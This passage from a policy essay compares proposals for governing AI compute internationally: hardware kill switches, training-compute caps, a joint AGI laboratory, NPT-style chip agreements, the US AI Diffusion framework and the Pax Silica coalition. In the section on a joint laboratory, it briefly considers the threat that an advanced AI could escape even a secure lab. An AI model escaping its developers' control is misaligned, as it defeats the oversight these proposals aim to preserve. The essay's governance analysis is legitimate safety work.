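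Manufacturers would build a security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops and other consumer devices. The hardware would stop working unless it received new digital signatures every week from all three of the major international bodies in charge, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies would have no practical way to switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain, so that the bodies couldn't pass them privately to a favoured government.

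Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design mainly to make exemptions harder. Governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. A law ordering data centres to shut down invites requests for exceptions, whereas this kind of lock makes exceptions technically difficult. By contrast, the MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, such as intelligence agencies' facilities, and its commentary admits that other countries may consider this unfair. Buterin would apply any necessary limits equally to everyone, and he also objects to export controls, which in his words start from "we trust our side, but not the other side".

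He also argued that rules based on the cost of training are too closely tied to current AI. He was criticizing a Californian bill, but the objection also counts against MIRI's cap. DeepSeek trained a very good model for only $6 million, and newer models do more of their computation while answering questions than earlier ones did. A cap on training can miss this kind of progress, whereas a switch that turns off the hardware stops every use of it. The switch's main drawback is that nobody could keep a hospital's AI system running while stopping a dangerous one.

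Buterin expects that having the switch would do developers little harm, because it would have no effect until somebody used it. MIRI's research agenda also calls for building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery for restricting dangerous AI internationally, to prepare for a coordinated halt later.

However, the AI chips in use today have no such lock. If every new industrial chip had one from now on, the old chips stayed in use and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, locked chips would make up about 91 percent of capacity after two years and 99 percent after four. A pause could not achieve the cuts Buterin has in mind before then. The older chips would keep running during a pause, and most of them are in the United States. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, could also leave the lock out. Some countries would therefore have more unlocked chips than others,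 even though the signatures would treat all locked devices alike.

Requiring all three signatures also makes a pause easy to start and hard to end, because any one body could refuse to sign, or fail to sign after a mistake or a cyberattack. Even if each body missed only one week in a thousand, the chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be about 14 percent. The bodies couldn't choose whom to stop, but they could time a pause to favor some companies. For example, a pause that began just before a Chinese company overtook its American rivals would greatly benefit those rivals.

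Buterin accepts that his plan has holes and could only buy time. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years. He wants people to use the time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

### The 2023 treaty and the joint laboratory

Two years before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their treaty covers military as well as civilian AI. Member states would review the cap at least once a year in Geneva, and each would have a seat.

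Miotti and Wasil's treaty also bans the possession and use of AI systems above the cap, so OpenAI would have to switch off GPT-6 Astra. MIRI's draft lets the leading companies keep the large models they have already trained. Banning those models would put leaders and latecomers in much more similar positions, but it would also give the leaders far more to lose by signing.

A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), would exempt only a joint international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), from the cap, letting it train larger models under high security. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) explains that member states would require their cloud companies to block such runs by anyone else. The treaty does not mention this exemption. Other proposals include similar exemptions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of possible treaties, describes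 a plan by Bilge in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP.

Supporters of a joint laboratory want the world to get some of the benefits of advanced AI, and to study how to make it safe, without a race between companies or countries. Opponents reply that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build such an AI safely, including an international laboratory. They argue that if training above the cap is dangerous, it is dangerous in the joint laboratory too, and that if it is safe, countries will want to do it for their own important projects. They also think the public would accept a ban without exceptions more readily than one that exempts an official body.

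This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because the danger depends partly on who does the training. A laboratory with no competitors could work slowly, test thoroughly and protect its models from theft. The argument is much stronger if the AI could escape from any laboratory, however secure. Bilge's plan partly addresses it with a second cap that nobody may exceed, including the joint laboratory. That cap is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used about 38 times that amount.

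Exempting a joint laboratory also makes the cap less neutral. *Taking control* has the laboratory, MAGIC, set and update the cap for everyone else. MAGIC could keep the cap low to protect its monopoly, so countries would have to agree on who runs it and who may use its models. They would again be bargaining over their own positions, which a single limit was supposed to avoid.

### Equal rules and equal effects

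A cap on training can be the same for everyone, but whom it affects depends on how large a model each developer can already train, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour matters more to the owner of a sports car than to a cyclist. Proposed caps vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Bans would start at 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in separate proposals by Miotti and Anthony Aguirre.

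| Ban on training above | Who proposed it | GPT-6 Astra's training compute as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil in 2023 | 940 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 94 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Bilge | 38 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti in another proposal | 0.94 |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have affected developers unevenly in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that about 30 models were above that level in 2025, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 was below it, so DeepSeek could have kept training models with that much compute, while OpenAI could not have trained another GPT-4. A Chinese negotiator could have proposed this cap as a neutral rule while knowing that it would hurt American companies more.

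A cap far below the leading models, like MIRI's, stops leaders and followers alike, but the leaders keep the models they have already built. A country without an advanced model could rent one from abroad or download a freely available one, but it could not legally train its own. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match GPT-6 Astra after a little over six years. The research ban is meant to prevent such improvements too, so the gap could last as long as the agreement.

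The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled Article I, is a precedent for such an arrangement. In his talk, Scher described that treaty as a deal in which the nuclear states keep their weapons and other countries get nuclear power as compensation. Countries that are behind in AI could see the MIRI draft the same way, with the use of existing models as their compensation.

A cap slightly above the leading models would soon stop the leader but let followers keep going until they catch up. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower now training at 10²⁵ would reach the leader's level in just over three years if its runs grew 4.3-fold a year. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes a rule that would make catching up somewhat harder for followers who copy. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's output, the compute used to train the large model counts towards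 the small model's total.

Aguirre's example of how such a cap could start is also far from neutral, because a single supplier state would impose the same limit on everyone. The US government would ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips not to exceed the cap.

The big American cloud and internet companies would lose the most money from a low cap, because they bought many of their chips to train models much larger than MIRI would allow. They could still use these chips to run existing models, so they would not lose the whole investment. Scher compared AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to ban in the 1980s. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, and he guessed the AI industry was about 30 times larger.

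Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks. They also estimate that the American lead is only about six months. An American government that believed both claims would have good reason to sign, but one that thought the risk was tiny, or the lead much longer, would see mainly the losses.

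They offer lagging countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. This is a reasonable answer for a country that only wants to use AI. A country that hoped to build its own AI industry would gain less and might also ask for compensation.

The commentary on the draft also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty limited every new battleship to 35,000 tons, whichever country built it, but it also limited Japan's total battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total. MIRI's cap on each training run resembles the limit on each ship, but the draft doesn't limit how much compute each country may hold. If holdings stayed as they are, the United States would still have far more compute than China for running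 existing models.

If neutrality were the only aim, the best cap would be well above anything developers can train today. Everyone can guess that OpenAI would be among the first to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. It is harder to say who would first reach 10²⁸, so more governments could accept that cap without knowing whom it would stop. But a higher cap also allows more capable AI, and MIRI wants a low one because nobody can say where the danger begins. The leading developers have all passed the limit MIRI recommends already, and they know what they would lose.

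## The case for trading access for restraint

A rule can also let each country decide by its own conduct whether it will be restricted. Negotiators would set conditions instead of naming countries, unlike the American scheme of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. Only governments that made their developers report large training runs and let inspectors into their data centres could buy advanced chips. Governments could consider such a rule without guessing whether they will lead or follow in AI, but they would have to believe that they could meet the conditions and that suppliers would then provide the chips.

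### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The usual precedent is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they have a right to take part in the exchange of civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

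The superpowers added this trade partway through negotiations. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only that nobody should pass nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries refused to accept a permanent division unless they got something in return, and American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. From 1967 the superpowers revised the draft treaty, and they added guarantees about civilian technology before the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

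Scholars disagree about how much this bargain achieved. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but protection by nuclear-armed allies explains part of that gap. Dane Swango, who studied the negotiations, argues that the United States never committed to helping countries that gave up weapons, and that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb. But after India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that this persuaded some countries to join. Access seems to restrain countries mainly when suppliers attach conditions to it.

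The NPT is a poor example of a rule based on conduct because it separates countries by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Nothing a country has done since then could move it into the group that may keep nuclear weapons. A chip agreement could instead depend on what each country does now.

### When a leader gains by sharing

Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to find out when such a bargain would hold in AI. It has two countries, a leader and a laggard, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, both choose whether to do research, which costs 1 unit and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. Any discovery new to both countries could be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody can tell beforehand which one it will be. Research can also cause accidents that harm both countries. At the end of each period, the country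 that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

A country gets the full value of a piece of knowledge in every period if only it has that knowledge, and half if both countries have it. If the full value is 0.9, sharing one piece lowers the leader's benefit by 0.45 a period and raises the laggard's by the same amount. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

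Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the deal, sharing ends permanently and the race resumes.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The payoff is 1 a period for winning and -4 for losing. These numbers determine how likely the laggard would be to win if both kept racing.

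| Leader's head start, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No | Yes |

A laggard that is very close would rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has too little to fear, so a deal is possible only when the gap is moderate. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries come often, any one of them is unlikely to be the breakthrough, ordinary AI knowledge is fairly valuable, and the stakes of the race are high. High stakes give the leader a reason to share, because it fears losing. If losing meant a loss of only 1 per period in this example, the leader would refuse to share at any gap.

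The result depends on the value of ordinary AI knowledge. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If it is very high, both countries race however far apart they are. The leader will also share with a country that has almost no chance of winning if that country's accidents would do enough damage abroad. Most chip importers are in roughly this position. Malaysia is very unlikely to beat the United States to a breakthrough, but somebody could use a data centre there to train a dangerous model.

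The bargain can also hold without perfect inspection. In some versions of the model, the leader can't observe the laggard's research, and the laggard still prefers receiving free knowledge to funding research that has a small chance of winning. If the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. This arrangement is more fragile, because an unlucky leader may run out of things to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

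Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. Under a payment deal, only the leader keeps learning, so the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

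### Belfield's three institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the nuclear precedent to chips. The plan starts with national laws that put extra duties on developers who train models above a compute threshold. Belfield takes the threshold to be 10²⁶ FLOP and expects it to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. GPT-6 Astra used more than nine times that amount. A developer would have to notify its government before a training run above the threshold and protect the model from theft. Later, it might also have to show that the run was acceptably safe or get approval for it. Auditors would check how large data centres used their chips, and regulators could hold back a model until independent tests showed that it was safe enough to release.

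An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards, monitor whether countries met them and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between government AI safety institutes. It would start with remote checks and add inspections of the biggest data centres much later. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle on a model inspection agreement.

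The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the standards. Members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that did not comply. Such chips are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected. Only five producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would need to participate actively, and a registry of chips could start with reports from six companies. Belfield argues that the threat would work because chips go out of date so quickly that no country can stockpile enough to ignore it. Producers would have their own reasons to enforce the agreement, since a "compute haven" without rules could undercut their companies and endanger their security.

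Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, had already proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones. An optional, stronger version would require each country to write these trade restrictions into its own law before being certified. Governments often fail to punish violations because each would rather leave the burden to others, but with the restrictions already in national law, punishment would follow unless someone made a political effort to stop it.

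### One importer's path through the system

Suppose the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants chips for its planned 5-gigawatt campus. Belfield mentions the UAE as a large importer that lacked effective rules for frontier AI and might resent the agreement. To get the chips, the UAE would first pass the laws described above. If it had too few experts to enforce them, it could ask the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose to monitor companies, but it would remain responsible for penalties.

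The UAE would then need a certificate. Belfield does not say who would vote on it, how long they could take, or whether the UAE could buy any chips in the meantime.

A certificate would permit the UAE to buy chips in large numbers but would not oblige anyone to sell them. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for exports, because governments also restrict AI technology for other reasons. The United States could still refuse a licence because of the UAE's relations with China, however well the UAE behaved.

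Suppose auditors find 5,000 chips missing. Under Belfield's registry, the last recorded owner would be responsible, and that might be a single company, but losing the certificate would hurt the whole country. The proposal doesn't specify how serious a violation must be, what would count as proof, or whether the UAE would get a warning first. By comparison, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has both a grey list and a black list for countries with weak controls.

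If the UAE lost its certificate, new deliveries would stop, but it is less clear what would happen to the chips already in its data centres. Belfield discusses hardware that needs regular permission to keep working, which would let exporters disable smuggled chips. The plan leaves open whether exporters could also disable chips that a country bought legally before losing its certificate.

Belfield's proposal includes no way to appeal. Members could reassess a country once it complied again, which helps a government that admits a fault and corrects it, but not one that believes the auditors miscounted. They would also have no deadline for doing so. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that could add no chips for a year would end up with about 30 percent of its former share, even if it then proved its innocence. A useful appeal would need judges independent of the exporting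 countries and a decision within weeks.

A country that really has fallen short may need help more than an appeal. When the UN's aviation body found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to help fix the problem.

### Who writes the conditions, and whom they bind

Conditions can favour particular countries without naming them. Belfield expects the standards to come from a network of AI safety institutes and from international AI summits. The network's members, as Belfield lists them, are the United States and its partners, and include neither the UAE nor Malaysia. These members could choose conditions that they can easily meet but that are almost impossible for other countries. For example, the research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and in 2024 no AI company met even the third.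 If the agreement required the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable foreign states, a country would probably need a first-rate intelligence service to qualify.

Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the IAEA, whose board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time. Influence over the standards would then also depend on meeting a condition, so a country that caught up in AI would gain a seat. Trager and colleagues would also include representatives of countries without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. Leading countries would still have the greater say, which they think may be necessary to get those countries to join.

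The conditions would also have to change as AI improves, so a country could lose its certificate without changing its behaviour. A grace period for existing members would protect them, but it would slow the response to a new danger.

The suppliers are harder to bind. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would have to follow the agency's standards themselves, but a chip embargo is a weak threat against countries that control the supply. If the United States broke the rules, Taiwan could in theory stop making chips for it, and the Netherlands could stop selling lithography machines. Belfield considers a similar threat when discussing whether allies could build AI without the United States, and doubts that East Asian countries could do without American protection against China.

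History gives little reason to expect great powers to bind themselves. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Major powers already had nuclear weapons when they banned biological ones, and the ban included no inspections. The United States left its missile defence treaty with Moscow once such defences began to look workable. Great powers accept non-proliferation more readily because it protects their lead. Even then, they may ignore violations by friendly countries or stop providing the benefits they promised.

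The import restriction that Trager and colleagues propose could give other countries some power over suppliers. American companies sell AI services around the world, and certified countries would have to stop buying many of them if the United States lost its certificate. That would hurt the buyers too, and Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version of their agreement could collapse if a major market left. Their plan would also let leading countries regulate their own companies, so that foreign inspectors would not learn trade secrets. This makes the plan easier for suppliers to accept, but other countries would have to trust the suppliers' regulators more.

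### The haves and the have-nots

Belfield accepts that critics could call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair for the same reason as the NPT. In principle the agreement is more open, because a certified country that followed the rules could buy the best chips and train the largest models, while a non-nuclear member of the NPT may not build a bomb however well it behaves.

Few countries could afford to train the most advanced models. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. He also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would gradually combine their largest training runs. A certified country outside that alliance might then have plenty of chips but no part in building the most advanced models.

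China's place in the plan is even less certain. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. The agency would then exclude China because of who it is, at least at first, so the rule would no longer depend only on conduct. Belfield replies that current controls already deny China advanced chips, and that the agreement would offer a way to relax them if China could give verifiable assurances. That offer means little unless a Chinese application would get a fair hearing.

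Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any non-proliferation regime for AI could avoid dividing the world in this way. They would compensate the countries left out by giving them access to AI over the internet, without handing over the model or the hardware. This could satisfy a country that mainly wants to use AI in its hospitals and factories. A country whose economy needs large numbers of the same chips that dangerous training requires will find restrictions much harder to accept.

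The NPT has lasted more than half a century despite its unequal terms, so resentment need not destroy a treaty. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest deadlock to a dispute over Iran, so the deadlock alone is weak evidence of a revolt against the nuclear powers. However, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing disputes not only over non-proliferation but also over disarmament and peaceful uses, the two things the nuclear powers offered the other members in return for giving up the bomb.

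### Whether importers would believe the promise

Chips give an importer less security than shared knowledge does. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its word because it can't take back the knowledge it has shared, which the laggard could use to race. An importer also keeps the chips it has bought, but they soon fall behind newer ones. Belfield counts this as a strength, because importers have to keep complying to buy more. For the same reason, they can do little if a supplier breaks its promise. Access over the internet is even less secure, since the supplier can end it immediately. Chip sales and internet access both resemble the payments that stop once the laggard is too far behind to race.

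Nuclear power has a partial remedy for this problem. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most reactors. A country that can't get fuel any other way can buy from the reserve if it accepts IAEA inspections and the agency has no unresolved concerns about its compliance. Belfield borrows heavily from the nuclear system but does not develop an equivalent of this reserve for chips.

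A simple stockpile would not work well, because chips lose value much faster than uranium. A reserve of 1 percent of the world's current AI computing capacity would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents. If nobody added to it and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be less than 0.1 percent of the total after two years. A guarantee would need to cover a share of each year's new chips, or computing time in several countries so that no single government could withdraw it. Suppliers would have to give up the right to refuse a certified buyer, which they value as diplomatic leverage.

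Belfield replies to critics that importers already depend on the suppliers' goodwill, because American export controls affect the whole world and have support from both main parties. Published conditions would at least give importers something to work towards, even without a guarantee. A refusal would also harm the supplier more than it does now, because other countries would have less reason to try to meet the conditions if the United States turned away a country that had met them all.

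## The case for supplier discretion, and how buyers hedge against it

Supplier states could also make no promises and decide for themselves who gets chips. The United States and a few allies already control the supply, so on this view they need no treaty. They would restrict a country or firm when they saw a reason to, and nobody would have to predict which ones.

### Why a supplier might refuse to bind itself

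Suppose American intelligence learns from an informant that a data centre company in Malaysia is passing chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The United States would have to persuade the other members of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement that Malaysia had broken the standards, which might mean exposing the informant. Its own export law lets it stop granting licences without persuading other countries.

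A single government can also close a loophole without other governments' agreement, though not always quickly. The US House of Representatives did not pass a bill to license cloud rentals until January 2026, more than three years after the controls on chip sales to China began. A treaty with many members would probably have taken longer.

Discretion also gives a supplier something to trade. It can offer more chips to a government that lends it a military base or removes Chinese equipment from its networks. Once a treaty entitles that government to chips, the supplier has to find some other reward.

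The most general argument for supplier discretion is that nobody yet knows what the threats will be. Suppose a supplier gains 10 from selling chips to a country if the country keeps its word, but loses 50 if the country passes them to an enemy, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. A supplier that has committed to sell gains 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). A supplier that can refuse, and always gets a correct warning, gains 9 on average (0.9 × 10). The right to refuse is therefore worth 5, though it would be worth nothing if the supplier knew before signing how the country would behave. Uncertainty, which Forethought treats as a reason to sign early, can thus give a supplier a reason not to sign at all.

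However, discretion benefits the supplier only while buyers expect it to be used sparingly, because they can choose not to build data centres. Suppose an honest buyer must spend 20 on a data centre that will earn 30 if the chips keep coming. It will build only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance of that. If it expects more interruptions, whether from false alarms or unrelated disputes, it won't build, and the supplier will sell nothing. That is worse for the supplier than the 4 it could have had by committing itself.

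### The AI Diffusion framework

The United States came closest to rationing compute worldwide in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and set out who could expect to get one. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the text, sorts countries into three classes.

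| Class | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No cap, and no licence needed for companies based in the group |
| Middle tier | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences normally approved up to a national cap and refused beyond it |
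| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others, with Macau | Licences normally refused |

The framework measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. A government that gave Washington assurances about security could get up to twice as much.

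A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But the national cap counted only licensed chips, so 30 unrelated companies could together have imported as much in one year as the cap allowed their country in three years. Exporters had to report shipments of more than about 200 H100s in advance, which would have helped officials notice such a pattern.

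Large buyers could exceed the cap if the United States approved them as one of two types of trusted operator. A "national" operator could be based anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and received a separate allowance in each country where it was approved. The allowance grew from 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, and none of it counted towards the national cap.

A "universal" operator had to be based in the allied group and needed only one approval to build almost anywhere. It could keep up to 25 percent of its AI compute outside the group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House expected 7 percent to mean hundreds of thousands of chips. With its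 current holdings, Google could have put roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the United Arab Emirates, six times that country's own cap.

Trusted operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, meet American federal security standards and report their chip holdings twice a year. A national operator normally had to list its customers, and its host government needed an arrangement with the US government. If either government ended that arrangement, the operator could lose its status.

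The framework also limited what countries could do with their chips. It required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The United States would normally refuse these licences to companies based outside the allied group. A trusted operator also needed permission to train such a model outside the group, though it could freely run models there. A middle-tier country could therefore have become a large host or buyer of compute, but would have had great difficulty becoming a leading developer.

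This threshold could rise automatically. If anyone openly released a more capable model, closed models trained with less compute than is needed to match it would no longer require a licence. That solves part of the problem with fixed thresholds such as MIRI's, which have to be changed by vote as technology advances. However, developers of open models, including Chinese developers, would then determine how much the United States controlled.

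### What the middle tier disliked

Poland's government protested at its place in the middle tier. The European Commission objected that the United States had restricted some EU countries but not others, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for American sellers rather than a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies. A Polish company that wanted to build a data centre in Germany would have needed a licence that a German company would not have needed.

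Other countries also had reasons to object to the size of the caps. India and Malta had the same national cap, although India has more than 2,000 times as many people. The cap of 50,000 H100s is about 0.3 percent of the world's AI compute, and would be less than 0.03 percent after two more years of growth at the present rate. That many H100s would use about 1 percent of the power planned for the new campus in the United Arab Emirates.

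The trusted-operator routes allowed much larger projects, as supporters could point out, but the biggest allowances went to companies based in allied countries, and every route required US government approval. A middle-tier government that wanted more compute had to accept American rules on security, Chinese suppliers and the training of advanced models.

In return, the framework offered some predictability. A company could look up its allowance for the third quarter of 2026 and plan a data centre around it. But in May 2025, four months after publishing the framework and days before exporters had to start complying, the United States announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that officials promised a replacement at some later date. Middle-tier countries were freed from the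 caps but lost the presumption of approval that came with them.

### Suppliers acting together

A supplier's discretion is worth less if its customers can buy elsewhere. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a common effort that it has tried to get other countries to join. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, argued at the Hudson Institute that opponents were using AI supply chains for political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". Some buyers of American chips would say the same about their own dependence on the United States.

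The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits its signatories to very little. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but the text doesn't define a trusted partner or provide a remedy if a supplier refuses one access. They also recognise the importance of helping one another enforce their policies on sensitive technology. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 countries along with the European Union and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. Bean considers the group promising but reports complaints that it is non-binding, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits.

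On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further accord, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including materials and know-how, that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

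The accord creates no trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Any concrete effect depends on what each government does later. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was not among the first ten signatories, though the Korean news site iNews24 reported that Helberg expected it to sign the following week, along with Germany and Sweden.

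Such a group makes discretion more effective for the United States. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands adopt similar definitions of sensitive technology, a country that loses American supplies will find it harder to replace them. A member with little of the supply chain gets a seat in the working groups and perhaps friendlier treatment, but no right to chips. Membership has not followed the old tiers. Five of the ten signatories were in the middle tier in January 2025, while Canada, then an ally without a cap, was among the countries whose absence Bean's critics complained about.

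*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the accord "an exclusive small circle" built in the name of security. The criticism is self-interested, but it is accurate about how the group works. Existing members choose who joins, and Pax Silica's founding text contains no test that China or any other country could pass to qualify.

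Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies, which would have a clearer principle of membership. They consider Pax Silica a good first step but worry that it relies too heavily on the Gulf states to build data centres. Those states can build quickly, but they have close ties to China and are in a dangerous region. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

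Their coalition would be a loose, informal network. Its members would speed up approval of one another's investments, agree on common rules for testing AI and do joint research on safety. They might also revive the Diffusion framework's tiered access to chips, but negotiate the tiers with allies. Members would get preferential access and a say in setting standards, such as those for data centre security.

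The United States has a practical reason to accept such terms. AI data centres will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, the United States is struggling to expand its power grids, and local opposition to new sites is growing. Allies have land, electricity and capital that American companies want. This gives them more bargaining power than they had in January 2025, when Washington wrote the tiers alone.

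But negotiated tiers would protect a buyer only if the United States kept to them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn governments against locking themselves in while so much about AI is unclear. A loose network fits that advice, but it also lets a later American president withdraw access that an earlier one negotiated.

### Why buyers look for insurance

American policy in 2026 gave buyers a reason to worry about supplier discretion. In June an export-control directive ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was concerned with domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it could find quickly. On this account, allies lost access by accident. Discretion appeals to a supplier because it allows fast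 action, which in this case left allies no time to object.

An ally can hardly protect itself against this kind of cut-off by behaving well, because the decision does not depend on its behaviour. It can try to improve its own outside option by becoming less dependent, or worsen the American one by making a cut-off more damaging to the United States.

### A frontier project for the middle powers

Leicht describes how middle powers (mostly rich democracies other than the United States) could build a leading AI model of their own. They would have to do it jointly, because no country could afford it or withstand American pressure alone. The most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but Leicht doubts they could be relied on to join because they depend on American security guarantees.

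The project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
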